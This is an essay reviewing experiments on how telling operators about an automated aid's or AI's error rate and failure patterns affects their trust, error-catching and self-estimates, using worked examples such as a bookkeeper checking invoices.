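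Two experiments give some reason to doubt that surprise has a large effect. In Jieun Lee's repetition of the pasteurisation experiment, trust differed little whether the pump's error was constant or random. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, surprising mistakes on easy tasks did not clearly put people off more than mistakes on hard ones. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Seeing five errors instead of one lowered the average bid by six cents, but seeing errors on easy diagrams instead of hard ones lowered it by only about one cent.

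The researchers suggest that being able to see clearly where a tool fails may matter more than whether it fails where people expect. In both groups the errors depended on how complex the diagram was, so the pattern was about equally easy to see. Participants also saw a summary of the tool's results before they bid, which may have given any surprise time to wear off.

### How often an aid fails, and where

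Suppose the bookkeeper now has 100 invoices, 25 of them in a foreign currency. The model gets 20 invoices wrong, all of them in a foreign currency, and she has time to check 25. If she knows only that the model gets one invoice in five wrong, she has to choose at random and will find five errors on average (25 × 20/100). If she also knows that the errors are all in the foreign-currency invoices, she can check those 25 and find all 20.

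If an operator knows only how often the aid is wrong and is 80% confident in every proposal, she is well calibrated, but her AUC is 0.5. If she also knows where the errors are, she can be certain of the 75 domestic invoices and 20% confident in the foreign ones, which raises her AUC to 0.97. Knowing the error rate can correct bias, but to gain sensitivity, operators need to know where the aid fails.

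The difference also affects how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose a check takes one minute and each error she misses takes up four minutes later. At an error rate of 20%, checking an invoice saves 0.8 minutes on average, less than the minute it takes. If she knows only the rate, she should check nothing and lose 80 minutes to errors. If a missed error took up six minutes, she should check all 100 invoices, because each check would save 1.2 minutes on average. The rate alone doesn't distinguish one invoice from another, so it supports checking all of them or none. If she knows where the errors are, she spends 25 minutes checking the foreign invoices in either case and misses none.

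Real operators are not as helpless as this, because they can often see for themselves that an output looks wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to measure how much they lose through each kind of ignorance. The researchers look at cases in which a person and an AI disagree, and define the person's reliance level as the share of these cases in which the final decision follows the AI. They then compare three scores:

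- *R* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and always chooses the one more likely to be right.
- *R*ᵐ is the best score that the ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the person did.
- *B* is the person's actual score.

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

Here Δ is how much the ideal decision-maker gains over always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss from following it in the wrong cases.

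Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment in which people answered LSAT questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. People followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a better idea of its overall reliability would have barely helped. This discrimination loss is probably an upper limit on what anyone could recover, because no real person knows, for every question, which answer is more likely to be right.

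The same researchers reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was far more accurate than people. Even the ideal decision-maker gained little from looking at people's own answers. Knowing where an aid fails is most valuable if the operator can do better than the aid in those cases. When the aid is better than the operator in almost every case, the operator needs to know little beyond its overall reliability.

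### Which patterns of faults people can learn

Knowing about foreign invoices helps the bookkeeper because she can recognise one at a glance. The cases where an AI fails are not always so easy to recognise. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied which patterns of error people can learn from experience. It calls the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong the AI's error boundary.

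Their participants played a game set on an assembly line. Objects of different shapes, colours and sizes went past, and an AI called Marvin labelled each one as defective or not. Participants could accept Marvin's answer or press a button to have the right answer computed. They earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they pressed the button. The researchers had decided at random which objects counted as defective, so participants couldn't judge the objects directly and could earn much only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

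If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting earns on average

4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents

This is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. A player who knew only that Marvin was right 80% of the time would earn nothing on average, whether they accepted every answer or none.

The researchers hired 25 people for each version of the game and varied the pattern of Marvin's errors. People earned more when the errors followed one simple rule, such as all red squares, than when they followed two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more features, because there were more possible rules to consider.

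How consistently Marvin followed the rule also mattered. When Marvin erred on 70%, 85% or 100% of the objects that fitted the rule and never on the others, the share of participants who made the right choice rose as the game went on. When Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, the share of right choices stayed close to 50% throughout.

That last result may exaggerate how hard the pattern was to learn. When Marvin never erred outside the rule, accepting those answers earned 4 cents each. With 15% errors there, accepting earned only 1 cent on average and sometimes cost 16. Some participants may have understood the pattern and still preferred the safe button. The researchers also removed the quarter of participants with the lowest earnings, to exclude careless ones. This probably removed some people who had tried to learn the rule and failed, so the easier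 patterns may look easier than they were.

One participant repeatedly lost money while learning even a simple rule this way. The rule was that Marvin was wrong about small circles. The participant first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, but then lost money on small blue ones. The participant learned to override those too, made another mistake on a red one, and only then realised that colour was irrelevant. Bansal and colleagues call a belief like the one about red circles over-fitted, because it covers too few of the errors. An over-generalised belief, such as that Marvin is wrong about all small objects, leads people to reject right answers.

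Each wrong answer that a participant accepted cancelled the earnings from four right ones. Someone who knew about the small circles beforehand would have avoided these losses. Advance knowledge should therefore be most useful when faults cause large losses and follow a rule that people can state and recognise. It might also help when the rule is too complicated for people to discover themselves. In the experiment by Popowski and colleagues, people had more trouble finding an algorithm's rule than applying it, though those who found the rule may also have been better at applying it. When faults follow no visible rule, people can be told only how often the faults occur.

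*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users "behavior descriptions" of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. Lee and See similarly recommend that training cover how reliable users can expect the automation to be and which situations affect its reliability.

### What happens to the self-estimate?

An operator who learns that an aid is less reliable than expected should also expect a worse joint result. How much worse depends on what operators believe about their own checking. Write *r* for the aid's reliability, *d* for the share of its faults that the operator catches and repairs, and *f* for the share of its right outputs that the operator wrongly overrides. Then

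joint performance = r + (1 − r)d − rf

Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time, and the operator catches half of its faults but also overrides 5% of its right outputs. If every repair is correct and overriding a right output always produces a wrong answer, joint performance is 0.80 + 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.86.

Suppose the operator believes that the aid is right 95% of the time, and that they catch nine in ten of its faults and never override a correct output. The next table shows what the operator expects after learning some of the true figures.

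| What the operator has learned | r | d | f | Expected joint performance | Overestimate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.995 | 13.5 |
| The aid's reliability | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.98 | 12 |
| The share of faults caught | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.975 | 11.5 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.90 | 4 |
| Both, and the share of wrongful overrides | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0 |

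An operator who learns only the aid's true reliability accepts that there are more faults but expects to catch nearly all of them. Each point by which the operator lowers *r* therefore lowers the self-estimate by only 1 − *d* − *f* points, here a tenth of a point, and the overestimate of 13.5 points shrinks by only 1.5. Learning only the share of faults caught does not help much either, because an operator who thinks faults are rare will not expect to miss many. Learning both removes most of the error.

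If someone accepts every output, *d* and *f* are both zero and joint performance equals *r*, so learning the true reliability would completely correct their self-estimate. Many participants in the LSAT experiments by Fernandes and colleagues worked roughly this way. On average they rated ChatGPT's score higher than their own, so they were not counting on catching its mistakes. A warning about reliability should improve the self-estimates of people like these more than those of operators who believe they check carefully.

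Some measured values of *d* and *f* are available. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten sets of data on people who made decisions with AI advice, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When people had the right answer and the AI disagreed, they kept their answer 80% of the time. When they had the wrong answer and the AI had the right one, they adopted it only 34% of the time. Combined with how often each kind of disagreement occurred, these figures imply a *d* of about 0.45 and an *f* of about 0.18, if people never abandoned an answer that the AI agreed with. Joint performance is then

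0.77 + 0.23 × 0.45 − 0.77 × 0.18 ≈ 0.74

which is slightly below what the AI achieved alone. This is an average over very different tasks, and in some of them people with advice did better than the AI. Berger and colleagues studied what people decided and not what they believed about their checking, so the data do not show whether people overestimate *d*.

Operators would probably find *d* hard to estimate, because they can count the faults they catch but usually do not see the ones they miss. An employer could plant known faults in the work and tell operators afterwards how many they had caught.

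### How a warning could do harm

So far *d* and *f* have stayed the same, but a warning may also change how operators check. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat finding an AI's errors as a signal detection problem. Besides sensitivity, they consider response bias, a person's general tendency to call outputs wrong. A warning that gives only the rate of faults may make operators more suspicious of every output without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones. They will then catch more faults but also reject more right outputs.

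A warning might make the operator who catches 50% of faults and overrides 5% of right outputs more suspicious, but no better at telling faults from right outputs. By the normal-curve index of sensitivity that Wiczorek and Meyer used for their quality inspectors, this operator might then catch 73% of faults and override 15% of right outputs. Joint performance would fall from 0.86 to 0.83, because in every 100 cases the operator would miss about five fewer faults but override eight more right outputs. That would be worse for the bookkeeper if all errors are equally bad, but it may be better for a doctor if missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test. If the warning instead helped the operator catch 73% of faults with no more wrongful overrides, joint performance would rise to 0.91.

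In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people already rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted them. A warning that made them more suspicious would probably have made their results worse.

Distrust may also spread to systems the warning does not cover. In four experiments, *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) found that people generalised more broadly from an AI's error than from a comparable human error, apparently because they saw AI as inflexible and unable to learn from mistakes. Operators of the simulated pasteurisation plants, however, kept their trust in controllers that worked independently of the faulty one. Perhaps they could tell pumps apart more easily than people can tell apart products that are all labelled "AI".

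A warning could instead make operators too confident, because they may assume everything it does not mention is safe. Suppose an operator normally catches half of an aid's faults. After reading a list of known weaknesses, the operator checks those cases perfectly and stops checking the rest. If the list covers 60% of the faults, the operator now catches 60% instead of 50%. If it covers only 40%, the operator does worse than before, even though the list is accurate.

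Knowing more about a system can apparently lead people to leave more errors in their work. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with a writing assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical text. Those whose introduction had given them a better understanding of how the system worked found it more usable but left more grammatical errors in their letters. The sample is small, and explaining how a system works is different from telling people about its faults.

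Even a complete list can go out of date. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, point out that an update can make an AI more accurate overall but change its behaviour in ways that conflict with what users have learned. Suppose an update cuts the number of invoices the bookkeeper's model gets wrong from 20 to 10, but all ten are now domestic. She still checks only the foreign ones, so she misses all ten errors and ends up with 90 correct invoices, instead of the 100 she had with the old model.

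## What happens when people learn of faults before they start?

The last section's reasoning suggests that knowing an aid's error rate should change how operators rely on it but not help them find its errors. Knowing where the aid fails should help them find more. Faults that people expect should also reduce trust less than faults that surprise them. Experimenters have tested much of this, usually with students and aids far simpler than a language model.

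### How often the aid fails

Systems that search sonar images for naval mines raise many false alarms, because their designers would rather have the crew look at a rock than miss a mine. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had 70 people look for mines in such images, in some blocks alone and in others with a system that drew a box around anything it took for a mine. The system had two settings. It was right on 83% of the images at both, but it made different errors:

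| | Low false-alarm setting | High false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, on 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Missed mines, on 50 images with one | 11 | 5 |
| Share of alarms that were right | 87% | 79% |
| Share of unmarked images that had no mine | 80% | 88% |

The lower two rows follow from the upper two. An operator who knew the system was at the high setting could therefore doubt its alarms a little more and worry a little less when it marked nothing.

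Before each block with the system, the researchers told one group which setting was in use and how many false alarms to expect. The other group knew only that the system made mistakes and that its settings could change. Nobody learned during these blocks whether an answer was right.

The informed group trusted the system more. Trust did not differ clearly between the two settings, which is reasonable because the system was wrong equally often at both. The uninformed group reported mines more readily when the system raised more alarms (an index of response bias fell from 1.12 to 1.01), while the informed group hardly changed (1.12 to 1.09). The two groups were equally good at telling images with a mine from images without one, and equally confident in their own ability. This fits the prediction that knowing the rate changes people's response bias but not how well they discriminate.

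The system did not help either group much. Participants got 70% of the images right in their first block without it, 84% in their second, and 81% to 82% with it. Their confidence was also lowest in the first block without the system, and it was lower with the system at its high setting than in the second block without it.

The informed group's higher trust has more than one possible explanation. The researchers measured trust only after each block, so informed participants may have lost less trust as they worked or started with more. The researchers also told them, in a script, that the system would raise a false alarm on 24% (or 12%) of the trials. Those were the rates for images without a mine, and the rates across all images were 12% and 6%. Participants who took the script literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as there were, and may have trusted the system more because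 it did better than they expected.

In the warehouse experiments reported in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers told people that a 75% reliable aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. Before using the aid, people expected the reliability they had been told. The estimates of those told 90% came close to the true figure after the first day, but those told 60% still underestimated the aid at the end, after two days of work in one experiment and four in the other.

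An overly pessimistic figure thus had a lasting effect on what people believed about the aid, but the groups differed little in how much they used it. This offers some reassurance to employers who worry that giving an honest error rate will put people off, though only for a moderately reliable aid and a task done alongside other work. The experiments measured forecasts, later estimates of reliability, and use. They did not measure whether people who expected a worse aid also expected to perform worse themselves.

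### Why it fails

Explaining why an aid might err can raise people's trust in it, whether or not the aid deserves more. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked at slides of terrain and decided, with an aid's help, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. At first, the students considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when the trust was unwarranted.

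A reason for an aid's errors is useful if people can recognise the cases it applies to. A student who knows that an aid mistakes shaded bushes for soldiers, for example, can look again when they see a shaded bush. But a reason can also work as an excuse. It makes the aid seem less likely to be broken, and so prevents the collapse of trust that can follow a first error. This can stop people from rejecting a bad aid as well as a good one. The rise in unwarranted trust suggests that the students took the reason at least partly as an excuse.

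A label may have a similar effect. In three studies, Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*, compared people's trust, how fast it recovered and their satisfaction after an error by a system described as either "AI" or "algorithmic". People responded more favourably to the AI. The researchers explain this by what people think caused the error: a system that follows fixed rules will presumably repeat the mistake, whereas one that learns may not.

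*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* found that people thought AI inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes when compared with humans. This is compatible with the previous finding, because people can think AI less adaptable than a colleague but more adaptable than a set of rules. In either case, they are guessing from the label "AI". Anyone who takes it to mean that a system learns from each error will be wrong about a model whose training has ended.

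Candrian and Scherer recommend that designers who cannot call their system AI should explain why an error occurred and point out that the task is hard. This may well win back users, but given the experiments with camouflaged soldiers, I would not assume that it makes their trust more accurate.

### Where it fails

The best evidence that describing an AI's faults can improve joint performance comes from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. The researchers gave each of 225 people one of three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Some people worked alone, some had an AI described to them as 90% accurate, and some had the same AI plus descriptions of its weak spots. Each person labelled 30 items, ten of which came from two categories in which the AI did much worse than usual. People in the last group saw the AI's accuracy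 for the relevant category displayed beside each of those ten items.

The descriptions could considerably raise the accuracy of people and the AI together. People corrected the AI where a description warned them, and followed it more on the items that had no description. One worry from the last section was that operators will treat everything outside a list of faults as safe. These participants seem to have done something similar, and it helped them because the AI was more accurate on the other items.

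The benefit varied, and descriptions added little if people could see the AI's errors anyway, or if they knew that the AI was probably wrong but could not find the right answer themselves. Rejecting the AI's answer is enough when there are only two possible answers, but someone who doubts its identification of a bird still has to know enough about birds to pick the right one from many.

People who saw descriptions did not rate the AI as more trustworthy or more helpful than people who had the AI alone, so measuring only trust would have missed the descriptions' effect. In the warehouse experiments, by contrast, people's beliefs about the aid changed but their use of it hardly did.

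Two features of this experiment probably made the descriptions look more useful than a briefing at the start of a job would be. Each warning appeared beside the item it applied to, so people didn't have to remember it or work out whether it applied. A third of the items also came from the AI's weak categories, so people had more to gain from knowing where it was weak than if such items had been rarer. If the AI got half of those ten items wrong and 90% of the other twenty right, its accuracy on all 30 was 77% rather than the advertised 90%.

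Drivers in one simulator experiment had to remember what they had read about adaptive cruise control. This system holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, but its sensors cannot handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes the experiment, which Beggiato and Krems also published in 2013. Each of the 51 participants read one of three descriptions of the same system, then drove the same 56 kilometres of motorway three times within six weeks. They also had a visual side task while driving, which a driver who expected trouble would probably set aside for a while.

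| Description | Trust and acceptance | Attention to the road in problem situations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Drivers put the side task aside when such situations arose |
| Left out the problems | Fell steadily and did not recover | Drivers did so only after meeting a problem |
| Included problems that never occurred | Started lower, then rose | Drivers became less watchful by the second drive |

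Drivers in the first two rows met the same faults, but their trust moved in opposite directions. This strongly supports the idea that surprise makes a fault more damaging to trust, although each group had only 17 people. The informed drivers' trust rose, whereas an informed operator's estimate stays level in the last section's calculation. Perhaps their trust rose because they found that they could cope with the faults. That would be a change in how they judged themselves and the system together, which the experiment did not test. It measured trust, acceptance, attention and, in what comes close to a forecast, drivers' beliefs about what the system could handle.

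Beggiato concludes that makers should conceal nothing and that more information is better in the long run, since even false warnings lowered trust only at first. The researchers who tested behaviour descriptions instead recommend keeping them few and short, as they did, because people start to ignore messages that appear all the time. This advice conflicts less than it seems to, because a driver reads a manual once, while a person labelling images would see a warning on item after item.

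### Practice with an aid that fails

Operators can also see an aid fail before they depend on it. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, analysed results from 23 of 24 engineering students trained to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something malfunctioned, an automated aid raised the alarm, named the cause and listed the steps to take. The students could check the tanks, flows and pressures themselves, but they had to click to see each reading, which disappeared after ten seconds.

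All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During practice, the aid worked perfectly for half of them. For the others, it missed two of ten malfunctions, and the experimenter made sure they knew. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled the first nine malfunctions correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

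| | Warned only | Warned, and saw the aid miss malfunctions in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute before an alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first malfunction that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About three in four | About three in four |

The groups were tiny, but the difference at the first missed malfunction was large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. By the second, the students who had only heard the warning did nearly as well as the others. They had learned from one failure on the job what the others had learned in practice. The training was valuable because it let the first failure happen when it could do no damage, which matters much more in a spacecraft than in a draft email.

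The last row shows how narrow the lesson was. Practice with missed alarms made people look for malfunctions when the aid was silent, but did not make them check its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the reverse happened. People who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look around more while the aid was silent. Training with failures also led people to check more in a companion experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of participants in that experiment followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 75% in the experiment with missed alarms. The two experiments differed in more than the training, so the training probably explains only part of that gap.

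Muir and Moray had found that distrust of one function of a component spread to its other functions. The students supervising the spacecraft instead judged each function on its own. This lets people keep trusting a sound function when another function of the same component is faulty, but it also means that a trainer has to demonstrate each kind of failure separately.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used a similar simulation with 88 students to see how long the effect of a failure lasts. They told everyone that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnoses. For half the students, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The aid then gave either five or twenty correct diagnoses, depending on the group, before a wrong one at the end.

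Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the automation fail before accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had. The number of correct diagnoses in between, five or twenty, made no clear difference. In the longer sessions, which lasted about two hours, students who saw an early failure checked 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and this gap did not close. The trust of students who saw the early failure fell sharply afterward and recovered slowly, but did not reach the level of those who had seen none.

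Checking more did not always help. Of the eleven students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had called up every reading that contradicted it. When the researchers questioned them afterwards, four of the five seemed to have looked at the readings without taking them in. People warned to "always check" can call up the right readings and still accept a wrong diagnosis. Researchers relying on logs of checking behaviour, the main evidence in these experiments, would count such an operator as careful.

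A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic about training. It concludes that simple practice does not overcome people's failure to monitor automation, and that neither training nor instructions prevent the errors people make by following it. The first conclusion agrees with the spacecraft experiments, because simple practice with an aid that works teaches people that it works. The second is too strong if it means that training has no effect. Practice with failures clearly reduced some errors, though it did not prevent all of them and did not help with every kind.

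### When practice makes people too sceptical

Showing people an aid's failures can also leave them with too low an opinion of it. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice from an AI that highlighted the words it based its advice on. Some participants first did a "debugging" exercise. They examined the AI's advice on eight reviews, corrected highlights that seemed misleading, said whether the advice was right, and then learned whether they had judged correctly.

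Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the exercise neither gave people a more accurate picture of the AI nor helped them decide when to follow it. People relied on the AI less afterwards, and when they saw its weaknesses early in the exercise, they underestimated it. He and colleagues suggest that people who overrate their own competence may be especially prone to this.

I suspect the choice of examples explains part of the result. The researchers set up the exercise so that the AI was right on four of the eight reviews. Suppose someone started out like the informed operator in the last section, expecting the aid to be right 80% of the time and holding that belief as firmly as if it came from 20 cases. If they took the eight reviews as a fair sample, their estimate would fall to 20 right out of 28, or 71%. Lowering it would be sensible on that assumption, but a mistake if the AI normally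 did better than in the exercise.

The spacecraft simulation gave people a more representative sample of failures. The aid failed on two of ten malfunctions in practice and on three of fourteen in the test. A trainer could still show many failures in a short time, but would have to tell people that the examples were selected and what the real failure rate is.

The order seems to have mattered because people gave extra weight to their first impression. An unrepresentative sample does not explain the effect of order, since four right and four wrong answers should lead to the same estimate whichever come first. Holland and Neyedli's participants also gave extra weight to their first impression when they kept trusting an aid that started out perfect and ended up worthless. It may therefore be better to let people see an aid do its ordinary work before showing them how it fails.

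He and colleagues measured people's estimates of the AI's performance, their confidence in each decision and their reliance on the AI. Their experiment is more informative than those that recorded only clicks and errors because it shows that people both relied on the AI less and gave lower estimates of its performance.

### Watching a generative tool make mistakes

These experiments used aids that flag a target, name a category or diagnose a malfunction. But a language model's output can be partly right or a matter of opinion, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. They add that the model's versatility can make it seem competent at everything.

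The diagram experiment in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* comes closer to this problem. Its 577 participants saw a tool fail on one, three or five of ten diagrams, and then bid for the chance to use it and win 50 cents. It made no clear difference to the bids whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams, but the number of failures did matter:

| Failures seen, out of ten | Average bid | Bid justified by that failure rate |
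|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column shows what someone would bid if they expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate and did not mind risk. For example, with one failure in ten, the chance to win 50 cents is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45 cents. By that standard, people who saw five failures should have bid 20 cents less than people who saw one, but they bid only six cents less.

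The bids were also low in every group, most of all in the group that had seen the tool do well. Caution with money may explain some of this. Participants also had to write the instructions themselves, and may have doubted that they could do it as well as the person in the demonstration. A bid therefore reflects how well participants expected to do with the tool more than how reliable they thought it was, plus an unknown amount of caution, so it is hard to say that the bids were wrong. But neither caution nor self-doubt obviously explains why the bids varied so little with what people had just seen.

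Before each diagram in the demonstration, participants also guessed whether the tool would succeed and earned ten cents if they were right, mainly to keep them engaged. The researchers also asked about AI in general before and after the experiment. The difficulty of the failed diagrams seemed to affect these answers. People who had watched the tool fail on easy diagrams lowered their opinion of how useful AI would be to them slightly more than the others did, though the difficulty had little apparent effect on their bids.

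### Do people judge their own results better after a warning?

Few of these experiments report how well people thought they had done. Knocton and colleagues asked people how confident they were in their ability to detect mines, but such a rating cannot be compared with a score. METR's staff, who knew how badly developers had judged the time AI saved them, reported smaller gains than other respondents, but nobody measured whether their figures were more accurate. So there is very little evidence on whether warning people about an aid corrects their estimates of what they achieve with it.

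The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with a sham AI. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, attached electrodes to the fingers of 64 people and told them that an AI would use the signals to adjust the pace of a task to their stress. The system actually did nothing, so it had no faults for them to discover. One group read that the system was reliable and had improved users' performance. The other read that it was unreliable and risky, and had made users perform worse and feel more stressed.

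Participants had to recognise letters that appeared for a twentieth of a second. Everyone did 200 with the supposed AI switched on and 200 with it switched off. Before and after, they estimated their number of correct answers in each condition.

| Letters right, out of 200 | Sham AI on | Sham AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' estimate, average of before and after | 142 | 130 |
| Actual | About 180 | About 179 |

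People did far better than they thought in both conditions. They still overestimated the AI's benefit, crediting it with nearly 13 extra letters when the measured difference was between one and two. On average, their estimates of their own performance fell by about 12 letters after they did the task, which made those estimates less accurate. The flashes were so brief that most answers probably felt like guesses.

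The negative description did not clearly change any of these estimates, but a study of this size could have missed a moderate effect. The best estimate is that the warning lowered the number of letters people thought they got right by about three, with a plausible range from a fall of 18 to a rise of 12. Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the system, which would also weaken the effect of any description. The data are therefore less decisive than Kloft and colleagues' conclusion that people's optimism about AI is robust to what they read about it.

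A second experiment suggests a simpler reason why the warning had so little effect. Ninety people read the negative description online and predicted how they would perform, without doing the task. Half had to answer questions about the description correctly before continuing, while the rest could continue whether or not they had understood it.

| Expectation for the AI compared with no AI | No need to pass the questions | Had to pass the questions |
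|---|---|---|
| Overall performance (1–7, 4 = no difference) | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Speed (0–100, 50 = no difference) | 70 | 61 |
| Additional letters right, out of 200 | 20 | 3 |

People who had to show that they understood the warning expected almost no gain in right answers, and the remaining gain of three letters could be due to chance. Many of the others had perhaps skimmed the text. But even people who had just confirmed that the system made users worse did not expect to do worse with it, and they still thought it would make them faster.

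These results concern what people think an aid adds. They don't show how a warning about real faults would affect people's estimates of their joint performance with an AI, because a sham AI gives no wrong answers to accept or catch. One could test this by repeating the LSAT experiments of Fernandes and colleagues and telling some participants that ChatGPT gets about a third of such questions wrong. The original participants overestimated both the chatbot's score and their own by about four questions. If their belief in the chatbot was the cause, the warning should lower both estimates.

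### How long the knowledge lasts

People can forget a correct warning within two months if they never encounter the problem it describes. In Beggiato's simulator, drivers who had read about problems that never occurred gradually stopped believing in them, and they were right, because the problems did not exist. The same thing happened on real roads with limits that did exist. Fifteen people with no experience of cruise control read the relevant parts of the owner's manual, which were correct, and then drove the same route ten times within two months. Their trust and skill levelled off after the fifth drive, at about 185 kilometres or three and a half hours. The limits they had read about but not encountered tended to fade from their mental models.

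A driver cannot easily tell a false warning from a true warning about something rare. Suppose a driver starts out 80% sure that a fault exists, then goes through 20 situations in which it could have occurred without seeing it. By Bayes' rule, the driver should now be 33% sure if the fault would appear in one in ten such situations, but still 77% sure if it would appear in only one in a hundred. A driver who has never been in such a situation has no new evidence about the fault, so if their belief in it fades, they are simply forgetting the warning.

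Practice is also least likely to remind people of rare faults. Beggiato therefore recommends that cars remind drivers of the system's limits from time to time, for example on the dashboard display. The effects of training with failures might last longer than those of reading about them, but the experiments with the simulated spacecraft don't show whether they do, because they tested people on the same day.

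Drivers gradually forget what they learned about the faults of cruise control, even though the system stays the same, whereas a language model can change while its users still remember what they learned. The bookkeeper in the last section missed every error of an updated model because the errors had moved to other invoices.

An update can also change how much an answer is worth, if the new model guesses more often when it does not know. Suppose that a company replaces one chatbot model with another, and that both get the same 100 factual questions. The figures are invented:

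| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 2 | 18 |
| Admissions that it does not know | 38 | 12 |
| Share of its answers that are right | 97% | 80% |

Someone who has used the old model for a month may have correctly learned that when it answers, it is almost certainly right. If they applied the same rule to the new model, they would accept 18 wrong answers instead of two.

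What users learned about a model before an update can mislead them afterward, even if the update doesn't make the model worse overall. In this example, the new model answers ten more questions correctly, and a user who knew how often it guesses could check more of its answers.

Some knowledge of an aid's faults stays true after such changes. Both models sometimes guess, so a user who remembers only that will be right about either. But this is the least useful kind of warning, because users don't learn from it how often to expect guesses or where to look for them. More precise knowledge of an aid's faults is more useful, but an update is likely to make it false sooner.

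The researchers behind the behaviour descriptions propose that developers repeat their tests after each update and release new descriptions with the new model. Each description appears beside the case it applies to, so users would not have to memorise the descriptions or unlearn old ones. This could work for an aid that sorts reviews or photographs into known categories. For a chatbot that takes questions on any subject, developers would have to choose which of its many uses to test and finish testing them before the next model came out.
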